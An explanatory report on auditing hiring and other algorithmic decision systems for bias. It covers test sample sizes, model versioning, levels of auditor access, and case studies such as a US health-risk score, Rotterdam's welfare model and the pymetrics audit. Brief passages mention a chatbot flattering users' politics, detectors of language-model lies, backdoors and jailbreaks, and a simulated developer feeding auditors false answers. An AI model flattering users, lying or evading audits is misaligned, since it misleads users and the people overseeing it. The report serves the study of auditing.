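Small numerical differences can remain even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. Servers process requests in batches, and the order of some calculations can depend on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The effect is usually tiny, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

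Other changes come from the people who run the system. A provider may update a model without changing its name. An employer may reword the prompt, which was enough to create racial gaps in the tests by Karvonen and Marks. Some products use retrieval, meaning they look up documents such as job descriptions or profiles of recent hires and add them to the prompt. The output can then change whenever someone adds a document, even though the model is the same. If the vendor retrains the model on new data, the weights change, and earlier test results apply only to the old version.

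### How much noise adds to the cost of a test

Random variation increases the number of runs needed to detect a small disparity. Suppose a system scores applications out of 100, and a woman's name lowers every score by exactly 1 point. If the system is deterministic, a single pair of applications that differ only in the name reveals the gap. If each run also adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, a single pair can't reliably reveal it.

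The difference between two noisy scores varies more than either score alone, with a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.1 points. An auditor usually wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap with a test at the 5 per cent significance level. With $\sigma$ for the noise in each run and $\delta$ for the gap, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 25 \times 7.84}{1} = 392$$

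The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Halving the noise, or looking for a gap of 2 points instead of 1, reduces the required number of pairs to 98. Looking for a gap of half a point raises it to 1,568.

An auditor could instead run each version ten times and average the scores. That reduces the number of pairs to about 39, but each pair takes 20 runs, so the total is still about 784. Auditors should usually use those runs to test new CVs, because the results then cover a wider range of applicants. But when a complaint concerns one person, only repeated runs of that person's application will help.

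Even a deterministic system may need a large test, because a name may affect some CVs more than others. If the gap averages 1 point but varies between CVs with a standard deviation of 3 points, an auditor needs about 71 pairs even without noise. Adding the 5-point noise raises that to about 463.

### Downloadable weights and hosted models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An auditor can keep a copy, control the temperature and batch size, and run the same model again years later. If the auditor also publishes the test inputs and lists the software and hardware, other researchers can reproduce the results without asking the developer for permission.

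A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users can only send inputs and receive outputs. The provider can change the model, add hidden instructions, or withdraw it. Once the provider withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat a test of it, however carefully the auditor documented the work.

Downloadable weights are the better basis for research, but testing them is not enough to establish how an employer's product behaves. The vendor may have trained the model further on its own data or compressed it to cut running costs. Either change can alter the scores, so results from the original download may not hold for the modified model in the product.

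### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

The British police tests show why an auditor has to check the version. The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software because the police were using it. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that the current version was 5.9 and that Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. A test of the newer version might have produced a much better result, but it would not have measured bias in the searches that the police were running.

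Auditors depend on the provider to assign version numbers reliably. Some providers offer both a general model name, which always points to the latest version, and a dated name, which is meant to keep pointing to the same version. An auditor should use the dated name and record it with every result.

A cryptographic hash is stronger evidence that a model has not changed. A program calculates this short code from a file, and changing a single weight in the file produces a different code. If a vendor gives a regulator the hash of each version on the day of release, an auditor can later use it to detect an altered copy. The hash should also cover the prompt, the filters, the threshold and any documents used for retrieval, because a change to any of them can alter who passes. The vendor still has to archive the files, since nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.

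A matching hash shows only that the vendor kept the file. The employer may have been running a different one. To check this, the auditor can take a random sample of past decisions from the employer's log, rerun the stored applications, and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. In a deterministic system they should match exactly. If a different version produced 1 per cent of the decisions and gave different scores, a sample of 300 would include at least one mismatch 95 per cent of the time. The auditor must choose the sample, because a vendor could otherwise select decisions it knows will match.

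Exact matching does not work in a noisy system, but an auditor can still compare averages. Suppose each score has the 5-point noise from the earlier example, and the auditor reruns 400 logged applications 20 times each. If the recorded scores came from the same system, they should differ from the rerun averages only by chance. This test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an overall shift of about 0.7 points. The auditor should also compare recorded and rerun scores separately for men and women, because an update that raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same amount could leave the overall average unchanged.

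Auditors can monitor a hosted model by submitting the same set of applications every week. They can use a permutation test to check whether the model changed between two weeks. They calculate the difference between the two weeks' average scores, then repeatedly shuffle the week labels at random and recalculate it. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, the model or the system around it has probably changed. With dozens of weekly comparisons, some alarms will be false, so auditors need to correct for multiple tests. Steady scores are evidence of stability only for the kinds of application in the test set.

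### Changes outside the model

Even when a system's weights are fixed, its results can change with the mix of people searched. In the British test, the National Physical Laboratory examined the people whom the software wrongly returned as the best match at a threshold of 0.70. When it searched for equal numbers of people from each group, 37 per cent of those wrongly returned were Black women and 4 per cent were white men. When it reweighted the same searches to reflect the people whom the police arrest, the share of Black women fell to 9 per cent and that of white men rose to 29 per cent. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can affect the outcome more than bias in the software does.

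A fixed model can also become less accurate as conditions change. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for scores based on data that no longer reflects current conditions. A hiring model trained on sales staff from 2019 will give the same CV the same score every time, even if the job has since moved online and requires different skills. A replay would reproduce the original score without showing that it no longer predicts performance.

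A test of the software also doesn't cover the people who act on its results. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review any potential match, and police must look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test how well they do this. If an employer logs every override, an auditor can at least compare how often recruiters reject highly ranked women and highly ranked men. But the auditor would again have to run an experiment on people to find out what a recruiter would have done with a different name on the CV.

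## What each level of access lets an auditor find

Few auditors get everything they need to replay past decisions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides the access auditors do get into levels.

With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and run the model's internals, such as its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and use the system, including training data, code, documentation and decision logs. Some arrangements are intermediate, or "grey-box". For example, a vendor might reveal the probability behind each yes or no but nothing else.

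An auditor may have one kind of access without the others. The Barcelona auditors had decision records but could not see how TalentClue's matching worked. Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights but no record of how employers use it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a developer's own staff may see everything. But outsiders and users often observe behaviour that does not appear in the developer's controlled tests.

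The table matches common questions about bias to the access that can answer them.

| Question | Access needed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes differ between groups in actual use? | Outside-the-box: decision logs and group membership | The cause of the gap |
| Does a name or another signal change the output? | Black-box, with the employer's settings | The effect of signals the auditor did not test |
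| Does a score mean the same thing for every group? | Outside-the-box: scores linked to later outcomes | How rejected people would have done |
| Which part of the system produces the gap? | White-box, or black-box access to each component | Why the developer built it that way |
| Did the prediction target or the training data cause the gap? | Outside-the-box: target, training data and code | How a different choice would perform, unless someone retrains the model |
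| Does a less discriminatory model exist? | Outside-the-box: test data and at least a sample of the training data, plus the means to train models | Whether the alternative would stay less discriminatory in use |

### Black-box access

An auditor with black-box access can run paired tests, repeat them to measure noise, and check whether the system has changed since an earlier test. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least this much access. An auditor who sees only the training data, training procedure or model design cannot tell how the deployed model behaves, because the same data, procedure or design can produce many different models. A black-box test also reveals little that the vendor considers secret, and it still works after the vendor changes the model's design.

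Black-box findings can be enough to make a vendor change its product. Verma and colleagues describe how the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products on a diverse set of faces. IBM, one of the vendors, responded by releasing more diverse training data and improving its software.

More queries often help an auditor more than access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between two groups' average predictions. They then trained a second network, acting as the auditor, to estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries. When that network was reasonably large, extra queries cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while revealing the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap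 is calculated from the classifier's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The classifiers had only five inputs and the data were synthetic, so the exact figures would not apply to a CV ranker.

An auditor who can only query a system cannot see how an employer uses its outputs. *An External Stability Audit Framework* (2022) tested Crystal and Humantic AI, two products that predict job applicants' personalities, with 94 participants. The auditors could compare personality scores for different versions of the same person's data. But they did not know how an ideal candidate was defined or what the thresholds were, so they could not assess whether hiring outcomes were fair.

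### White-box access

If the model is small, its weights may be enough to explain a difference in outcomes between groups. Suppose the sales manager software adds up points for each feature of an application and subtracts four points for every year of a career gap. An auditor can find this rule by reading the weights, whereas a paired test of names would miss it. The auditor still needs data on who has career gaps to work out how much the rule disadvantages women.

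Large neural networks have no such readable list, but an auditor can examine their activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an application. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is fairly strong evidence the chatbot is not adapting its answers to the user's politics.

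An auditor could use the same method to look for an applicant's sex in a hiring model's activations. If a classifier can detect it, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether the model uses it, the auditor has to alter the activations and see whether the decisions change, as Karvonen and Marks did with race.

White-box access also gives the auditor gradients, which measure how a small change in each input or activation would affect the output. The auditor can use them to look for the kinds of application where a signal matters most, instead of trying thousands of CVs at random.

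These tools can fail on cases unlike those used to develop them. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to identify lies from language models' activations and outputs. They scored the detectors by how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.50. With the most data and access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. A detector for racial bias that works on CVs for sales jobs might likewise fail on nurses' CVs.

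Even a complete set of weights does not show who applied, what threshold the employer set, or whether recruiters followed the ranking.

### Outside-the-box access

Decision logs let an auditor measure the gap in actual use, and linked performance data can show whether errors fall more heavily on one group. The auditor can trace the gap to development choices by examining the prediction target, the training data and the code. For example, Casper and colleagues point out that if an unrepresentative group of people labelled the training data, the model may have learned that group's social biases.

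An audit based on records alone can also lead to redress. When critics raised concerns about an algorithm that DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used to administer grants, the agency gave outside auditors its data and documentation. Verma and colleagues report that the audits revealed the algorithm's discriminatory impact and led to recourse for the students affected.

Documents show what the developer intended, which may differ from what the system does. Logs cover only decisions the system has made. The auditor has to run the system to find out how it would treat a kind of applicant who has not yet applied.

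### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and cannot examine components separately. They add that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs to pass them. Explanations based on outputs alone are often wrong, and the results give little guidance on how to fix a fault.

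Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audited HireVue, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) on her blog, mathbabe. She sells this kind of audit, so she has a stake in the argument, but she also has experience carrying them out. She writes that her firm uses all the historical data it can get on how real people were treated, so it does not rely on invented inputs. In her view, an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, while finding the cause is an engineer's job, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She says that biased reasoning does not matter to an auditor if the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, and that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense.

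Part of the disagreement is about what "black box" means. Historical records of real people count as outside-the-box information under Casper and colleagues' definition, and companies often refuse to release them. O'Neil gets them from clients, or from regulators who can demand them. An outside researcher with only a login to the product could not do the same audit.

Many of the technical arguments for white-box access concern risks other than bias. Casper and colleagues discuss jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. A single such input can be dangerous, and an auditor could miss it even after sending a million ordinary queries. Casper and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, to uncover harmful abilities that it does not normally display. An auditor does not need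 these methods to measure a gap in selection rates, because the gap appears across many ordinary applications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors access to incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, but its purpose is to verify AI companies' claims about safety and security.

Casper and colleagues' point about components applies to bias because a Title VII plaintiff usually has to identify the practice that causes a disparity. They are also right that balanced results can hide biased reasoning, as in the earlier example of applicants with and without degrees. O'Neil would answer by running more tests. Comparing applicants with the same qualifications would catch that problem, but not a bias that appears only in a group or job that the records do not cover.

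The strongest reason to look inside a model when testing for bias is that its developer may manipulate the answers an auditor sees. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, although they listed manipulation as a subject for further work. Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, later simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's output for a different person. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess which were false, scoring about 0.50 on the same kind of scale as the lie detectors. Access to the model's internals raised the average score to about 0.7, which still leaves many false answers undetected. An auditor of a hiring system can also rerun a sample of logged decisions.

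### How much access one audit needs

Cen and Alur suggest working out the necessary access by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor states the rule, decides what to presume until the evidence shows otherwise, and chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms. The auditor can then calculate what evidence would settle the question. If the rule concerns only selection rates and impact ratios, as in New York City's law, they doubt that an auditor who knows what the real applicants are like needs more than black-box access. In practice, the auditor often needs the employer's records to learn that.

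An audit's result can depend on whether the regulator presumes compliance or a violation. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points, and the software passes 50 of 100 men and 46 of 100 women. The measured gap is 4 points, but with so few applicants the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −10 to 18 points. This evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption, so the vendor passes if the regulator presumes compliance and is not cleared if it presumes a violation.

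A vendor presumed compliant therefore benefits from releasing few records, because a small sample rarely proves anything against it, while a vendor presumed non-compliant has to release enough records to show that it complies. If the measured gap were 1 point and about half of all applicants passed, the vendor would need records for roughly 850 people in each group to show at the 5 per cent level that the true gap is below 5 points. Presuming non-compliance could therefore get auditors more data without any new right to inspect the model, although it would be hard on small employers, who may never have that many applicants.

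### Cost in place of illness in a US health-risk algorithm

US hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, using records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

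An audit of selection rates would have missed the problem and made white patients appear disadvantaged under the four-fifths rule. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 18.2 per cent of the programme, so they enrolled at roughly 1.6 times the rate of white patients.

The medical records showed that Black patients should have been enrolling at an even higher rate. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Selecting patients so that Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill would have raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

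The algorithm was biased because its developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. In the hospital's data, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions on average than white patients but cost only 12 per cent more. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

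The researchers found this because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with data on the patients' later health. They did not need its weights. A paired test that changed only the patient's race would have found nothing, since HealthExec reports that the algorithm did not track race. The case supports Casper and colleagues on the value of outside-the-box information, but it also supports O'Neil's practice of studying what happened to real people.

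The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients* reports that the manufacturer found the same bias, with Black patients having 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. Retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent, according to HealthExec. According to NIHCM, a US health care foundation, the researchers measured the improvement by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same risk score. They also offered other organisations free help removing bias from their algorithms.

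A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data largely resolve the concern about using a single centre. Other risk scores need their own audits, particularly if they also predict cost.

### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud model

In 2017 the Dutch city of Rotterdam began using a model to rank welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud, to help choose whom to investigate. It paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data could lead to biased results, according to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

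Those auditors had identified a risk of bias, which journalists later measured. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023), working with the magazine WIRED, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for the code, model files and training data of such systems. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file, and did so after a year of negotiations. The city also accidentally released the training data in the source code of some charts it had sent.

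The journalists used this material to rebuild the system and test how it scored people. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Being female, young, a parent or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's risk score. They also concluded that the model was inaccurate.

The model file let the journalists change one characteristic at a time and recalculate the score without asking the city to run anything. Unlimited black-box queries could have produced many of the same comparisons. With the training data, the journalists could also see the personal information the city had collected and used to build the model, which queries could not have shown them. In an account published by the Pulitzer Center, the team says this access let it prove discrimination and show readers how it worked.

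An auditor can't tell from a higher score alone how often the city wrongly investigated women. That would require records of whom the city investigated and what it found, ideally including a random sample of recipients like the one the IRS uses.

Rotterdam had full access to this material from the start, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Lighthouse Reports later analysed Amsterdam's years-long attempt to build an unbiased welfare-fraud model.

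### The pymetrics audit of 2020–21

Pymetrics gave outside auditors far more access than most vendors do. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) describes the audit, which a Northeastern University team carried out in summer 2020. The company funded it through a grant to the university, paid in full before the team delivered its findings. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results and made their contract and budget public. They agreed to keep the company's code, data and internal manuals confidential, and to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it publicly.

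The team auditing Pymetrics received the company's source code, internal documentation and eight notebooks, which are files that record the steps a data scientist takes to build a model. One notebook was a blank template. The other seven came from completed projects for employers, and one of those included the data used to train and test the model. Pymetrics had chosen five of the seven at random from the previous six months. The team worked on a virtual machine that the company supplied, and watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the process matched the code.

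The auditors checked whether pymetrics' process produced models that satisfied the four-fifths rule. They found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They also fed it deliberately biased data to see whether an unfair model could get past the checks. Each time, the software either corrected for the bias or failed to produce a model. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

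The audit team had agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule or test for bias against groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. The audit also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or review the company's annual checks of how deployed models treated real applicants. It therefore covered how pymetrics tested models before release but not their results in use.

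The team assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith and had supplied representative material. The team also relied on the company for some of the information it reported, including that more than 75 per cent of players completed the survey asking for their race and gender. In later records from pymetrics, about 60 per cent of applicants had not stated their race. The two figures may describe different groups of players, but an auditor with the decision logs could have checked whether they did.

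*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the peer-reviewed version of the audit, had four pymetrics employees among its eight authors. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in real applications, but this does not show that the audit was wrong about the code, because a model can pass a bias test on a test group and still produce adverse impact among the people who apply. Even full access to the code could not have shown the auditors what happened to those applicants.

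### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The last step of a disparate-impact case depends on finding a less discriminatory alternative that works equally well for the employer. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that such an alternative often exists because many different models can predict an outcome with the same accuracy but choose different people.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer can interview 80 of them.

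| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio for women | Good performers among the 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 42 | 38 | 0.90 | 60 |

The employer gets the same number of good performers from either model, so it would have trouble arguing that it needs model 1. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes a proposal by legal scholars that companies should have to search for models like model 2 before they deploy one. A vendor is well placed to search because it already has the data and usually trains several versions anyway.

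A rejected applicant is in a much worse position. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the obstacles. Training a rival to a large commercial model costs more than most plaintiffs can afford. The plaintiff could ask for the training data, or for the model itself as a starting point, but the vendor may claim that both are trade secrets, and a judge may agree.

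The team proposes a way to show that a less discriminatory model exists without building it. A graph can plot every possible model by its prediction error and its gap between groups. The models whose gap cannot shrink without an increase in error lie along one edge, called the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model is well away from that edge, a less discriminatory model with equal or lower error must exist.

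Finding the frontier for large models would normally require training many of them. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how it moves as models and datasets grow. A plaintiff would train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them, and extrapolate to the size of the employer's model. The plaintiff would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it, but not the employer's weights.

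The formula gives an upper limit on the lowest error achievable at each gap. In principle this favours caution, because a model with more error than the limit can definitely be improved. But the plaintiff has to estimate the formula's parameters, so the extrapolation could be wrong. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, with one measure each of accuracy and fairness. A court might also want to see an actual model the employer could have adopted, not just a curve showing that one exists.

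A vendor can also mislead itself if it compares many models on the same test group and keeps the one with the smallest gap, because it will partly be selecting for luck. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The smallest measured gap will average about 2.5 points. The effect is usually weaker in practice because models tested on the same people tend to share errors.

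Pymetrics ran a search of this kind. According to its documentation, it retrained models until one satisfied the four-fifths rule, and when models performed equally well, it chose the one with the least estimated bias. Its later records still show adverse impact, which is why a vendor should test the chosen model again on a fresh sample and then on actual applicants.

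## What is lost when decisions and systems are poorly documented

Anyone who wants to test a model on actual applicants needs a record of who applied, how the system scored them and what happened next. Such records are often incomplete. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documentation as slow and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once in a fast-moving industry. As a result, auditors later ask questions that nobody can answer from the remaining records.

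### The records an audit needs

| Record | What an auditor cannot find out without it |
|---|---|
| Purpose and prediction target | Whether the system predicts something suitable, such as sales, or a biased substitute, such as managers' opinions |
| Origin of the training data | Whether past discrimination, or the absence of a group, shaped the model |
| Test results by group | Whether the vendor knew of a gap before release |
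| Version history | Which model made a decision, and whether an update changed the gap |
| Thresholds and filters, with dates | Whether the gap comes from the scores or from the employer's settings |
| Each application and its score | Whether the system would give the same result again, and what another rule would have done |
| Human overrides and the reasons for them | Whether the software or the recruiters caused the gap |
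| Final outcomes | Whether people with the same score did equally well in the job |

Some of these are easier to replace than others. If the vendor kept the model and the test data, an auditor can run a missing group test. If the log contains every score and decision, the auditor can usually work out a missing threshold from the lowest score that passed. But nobody can reconstruct an application the employer deleted or a reason the recruiter never wrote down, so an employer that can't log everything should start with applications and recruiters' reasons.

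If an employer stores only the final interview list, an auditor can't tell whether a disparity came from the software or from recruiters who overrode it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews 60 of the men and 40 of the women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The software may have recommended those 60 men and 40 women, and the recruiters accepted the list. Or the software may have recommended 50 of each, and the recruiters added ten men and removed ten women. The final list is the same either way, but the employer would need to replace the model in the first case and the recruiters in the second.

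### Seven stages at Barcelona Activa

Eticas, Galdón-Clavell's firm, had to audit Barcelona's employment agency without most of these records. The firm had about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each showing how far a candidate got with one vacancy. The entries also recorded the candidate's sex, age, country of origin and education, and the job's sector, salary band and hours. Eticas divided the agency's process into seven stages.

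| Stage | How a gap could arise | What the auditors lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | The employer asks for more experience than the job needs | Any documented review of the requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | One person makes all the later judgements | A way to compare analysts |
| 3. The analyst chooses keywords | Neutral-looking words favour one group | The keywords |
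| 4. The analyst searches TalentClue | The analyst filters by sex or age, or the software ranks one group lower | The filters used and the matching method |
| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | The search misses suitable people | A record of who was left out |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | The analyst prefers one group | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | The employer discriminates | Systematic data on what happened after the shortlist |

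Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of recorded hires, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it appears, because the agency did not systematically find out whom employers hired. A difference of that size would have been significant with more than about 3,300 recorded hires, so the result seems to rest on no more than that number, which is less than 1 per cent of the entries.

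The shortlisting records were much fuller, and they showed gaps in some kinds of job but not others.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

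The gaps in mid-salary, high-salary and full-time jobs are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the audit reports salary and hours separately, so the mid-salary and full-time results may largely describe the same vacancies. The salary figures must also leave out many entries that had no usable salary, because men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89 per cent was higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands.

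Each ratio also pools many vacancies, so it could show a gap that does not exist in any single vacancy. This could happen, for example, if the searches matched women more often to vacancies with long candidate lists.

### Why the audit could not identify the cause

The gaps could come from the candidates, the software, the analysts or a combination. Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much each contributed without data on experience or qualifications, access to TalentClue's matching method or a record of the analysts' reasons.

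According to the audit, women's own preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts, not candidates, decide who is matched to which vacancy. That rules out differences in where people chose to apply, but not differences in experience.

Part of the inequality arose before anyone drew up a shortlist. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for the vacancies matched to women and €17,639 for those matched to men. Men had the higher average in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12 of them, so the gap was not just a result of women working in lower-paid industries. An auditor would need to rerun the original searches with different keywords to find out whether the keywords caused the gap. The agency never saved those searches, although the software must have received them.

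Because the excluded candidates were not recorded, the gap between men and women could be much larger than the table shows, or there could be no gap. Suppose the agency's database contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women who suit a set of mid-salary jobs. If the searches return all the men but only half the women, and the analysts then shortlist them at the rates in the table, about 95 men and 37 women reach the shortlist. The impact ratio for the whole process is then 0.39 instead of 0.786. But if the searches return all the women and only 786 of the men, about 74 of each reach the shortlist and the ratio is 1.

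Poor documentation also leaves the absence of candidates aged 55 and over unexplained. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and by sex, but the agency did not record whether they did so. A recorded upper age limit of 54 would have been direct evidence of age discrimination. Without a record of the searches, the auditors could not tell whether analysts had filtered out older people, older people had never registered, employers' requirements had excluded them, or someone had removed them when preparing the data.

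### The narrowing gap and the limits of the data

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy. When everyone's chances halve, the gap in percentage points halves too, even though women's chances relative to men's stay the same.

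The general decline in rates accounts for roughly three of the five points by which the gap narrowed, and women's relative position improved as well. This rough estimate assumes equal numbers of men and women. A gap of 6.5 points around an average of 18 per cent then means rates of about 21 and 15 per cent, a ratio of 0.69. In 2022 the rates would have been about 9.7 and 8.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.87. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the gap would still have shrunk to about 3.3 points. The audit found no record of a software change or a deliberate effort to reduce the gap, so the reason for women's relative improvement is unknown.

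Some of the other findings rest on small numbers. The agency shortlisted 3.51 per cent of candidates recorded as non-binary or other, which is 0.295 times the rate for men. That is ten people out of 285, compared with about 34 at the men's rate, so the shortfall is too large to be chance. The audit also reports that the agency forwarded none of this group to employers. But the agency forwarded only about half a per cent of Spanish candidates, and at that rate it would be expected to forward one or two people out of 285, so zero is weak evidence of a disparity.

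The audit's figures are not always consistent. It says 24 per cent of records lack a gender, but it also counts more than 240,000 men and more than 240,000 women, which would leave at most 17,000 of the 497,000 entries without one. It counts 242 candidates from outside the EU and says the agency forwarded 0.077 per cent of them, which is less than one person. Perhaps some figures count people and others count entries. This matters for the main results because a ratio of 0.786 is so close to the 0.8 threshold that a fairly small difference among candidates of unknown gender could move it across.

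### Model cards and datasheets

In 2018, two groups of researchers proposed standard documents that would prevent some of these problems. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, suggested that every released model should come with a "model card" of one or two pages. The card has nine sections:

- model details, including the developer, date and version
- intended use, including uses the model is not suitable for
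- factors that may affect performance, such as demographic groups
- metrics, including the decision threshold
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative results for each group and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The case for reporting results for combinations of groups goes back to a failed 1976 lawsuit, in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The court reasoned that the company hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men in factory jobs. Reporting results separately by sex and by race would have hidden the absence of Black women.

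The proposal requires less information about training data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to describe these data fully, and in that case ask for a minimum, such as how the data are distributed across groups. They also say a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

A companion proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), covers the data. It takes the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results. The datasheet for a dataset is a list of questions about why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers.

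Several of those questions would help an auditor of the sales manager software. One is whether each record has a label or target. If the answer were "annual review scores", the auditor would know to check whether managers had underrated women. Another is whether the data are a representative sample of some larger group, and how anyone verified this. A vendor that had trained its model on one client's current sales staff would have to admit that the data left out everyone the client had rejected.

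Even a perfect model card and datasheet would cover only the first five records in the list at the start of this section. They would cover the fifth only in part, because the vendor's card gives the threshold used in its tests, not the one the employer later chose. The applications, scores, overrides and outcomes are created only when the employer uses the system. Barcelona Activa could have had a full model card from TalentClue without knowing which keywords its own analysts had typed.

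### How completely developers fill them in

Almost all popular public models now have model cards, but the contents are uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found cards for 498 of them. Only 183, or 37 per cent, contained any keyword related to harmful bias or to homogenisation, meaning outputs that become too uniform. The share with test results by group must be lower, because the count includes cards that only mention the subject. Safety sections often consisted of general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested it.

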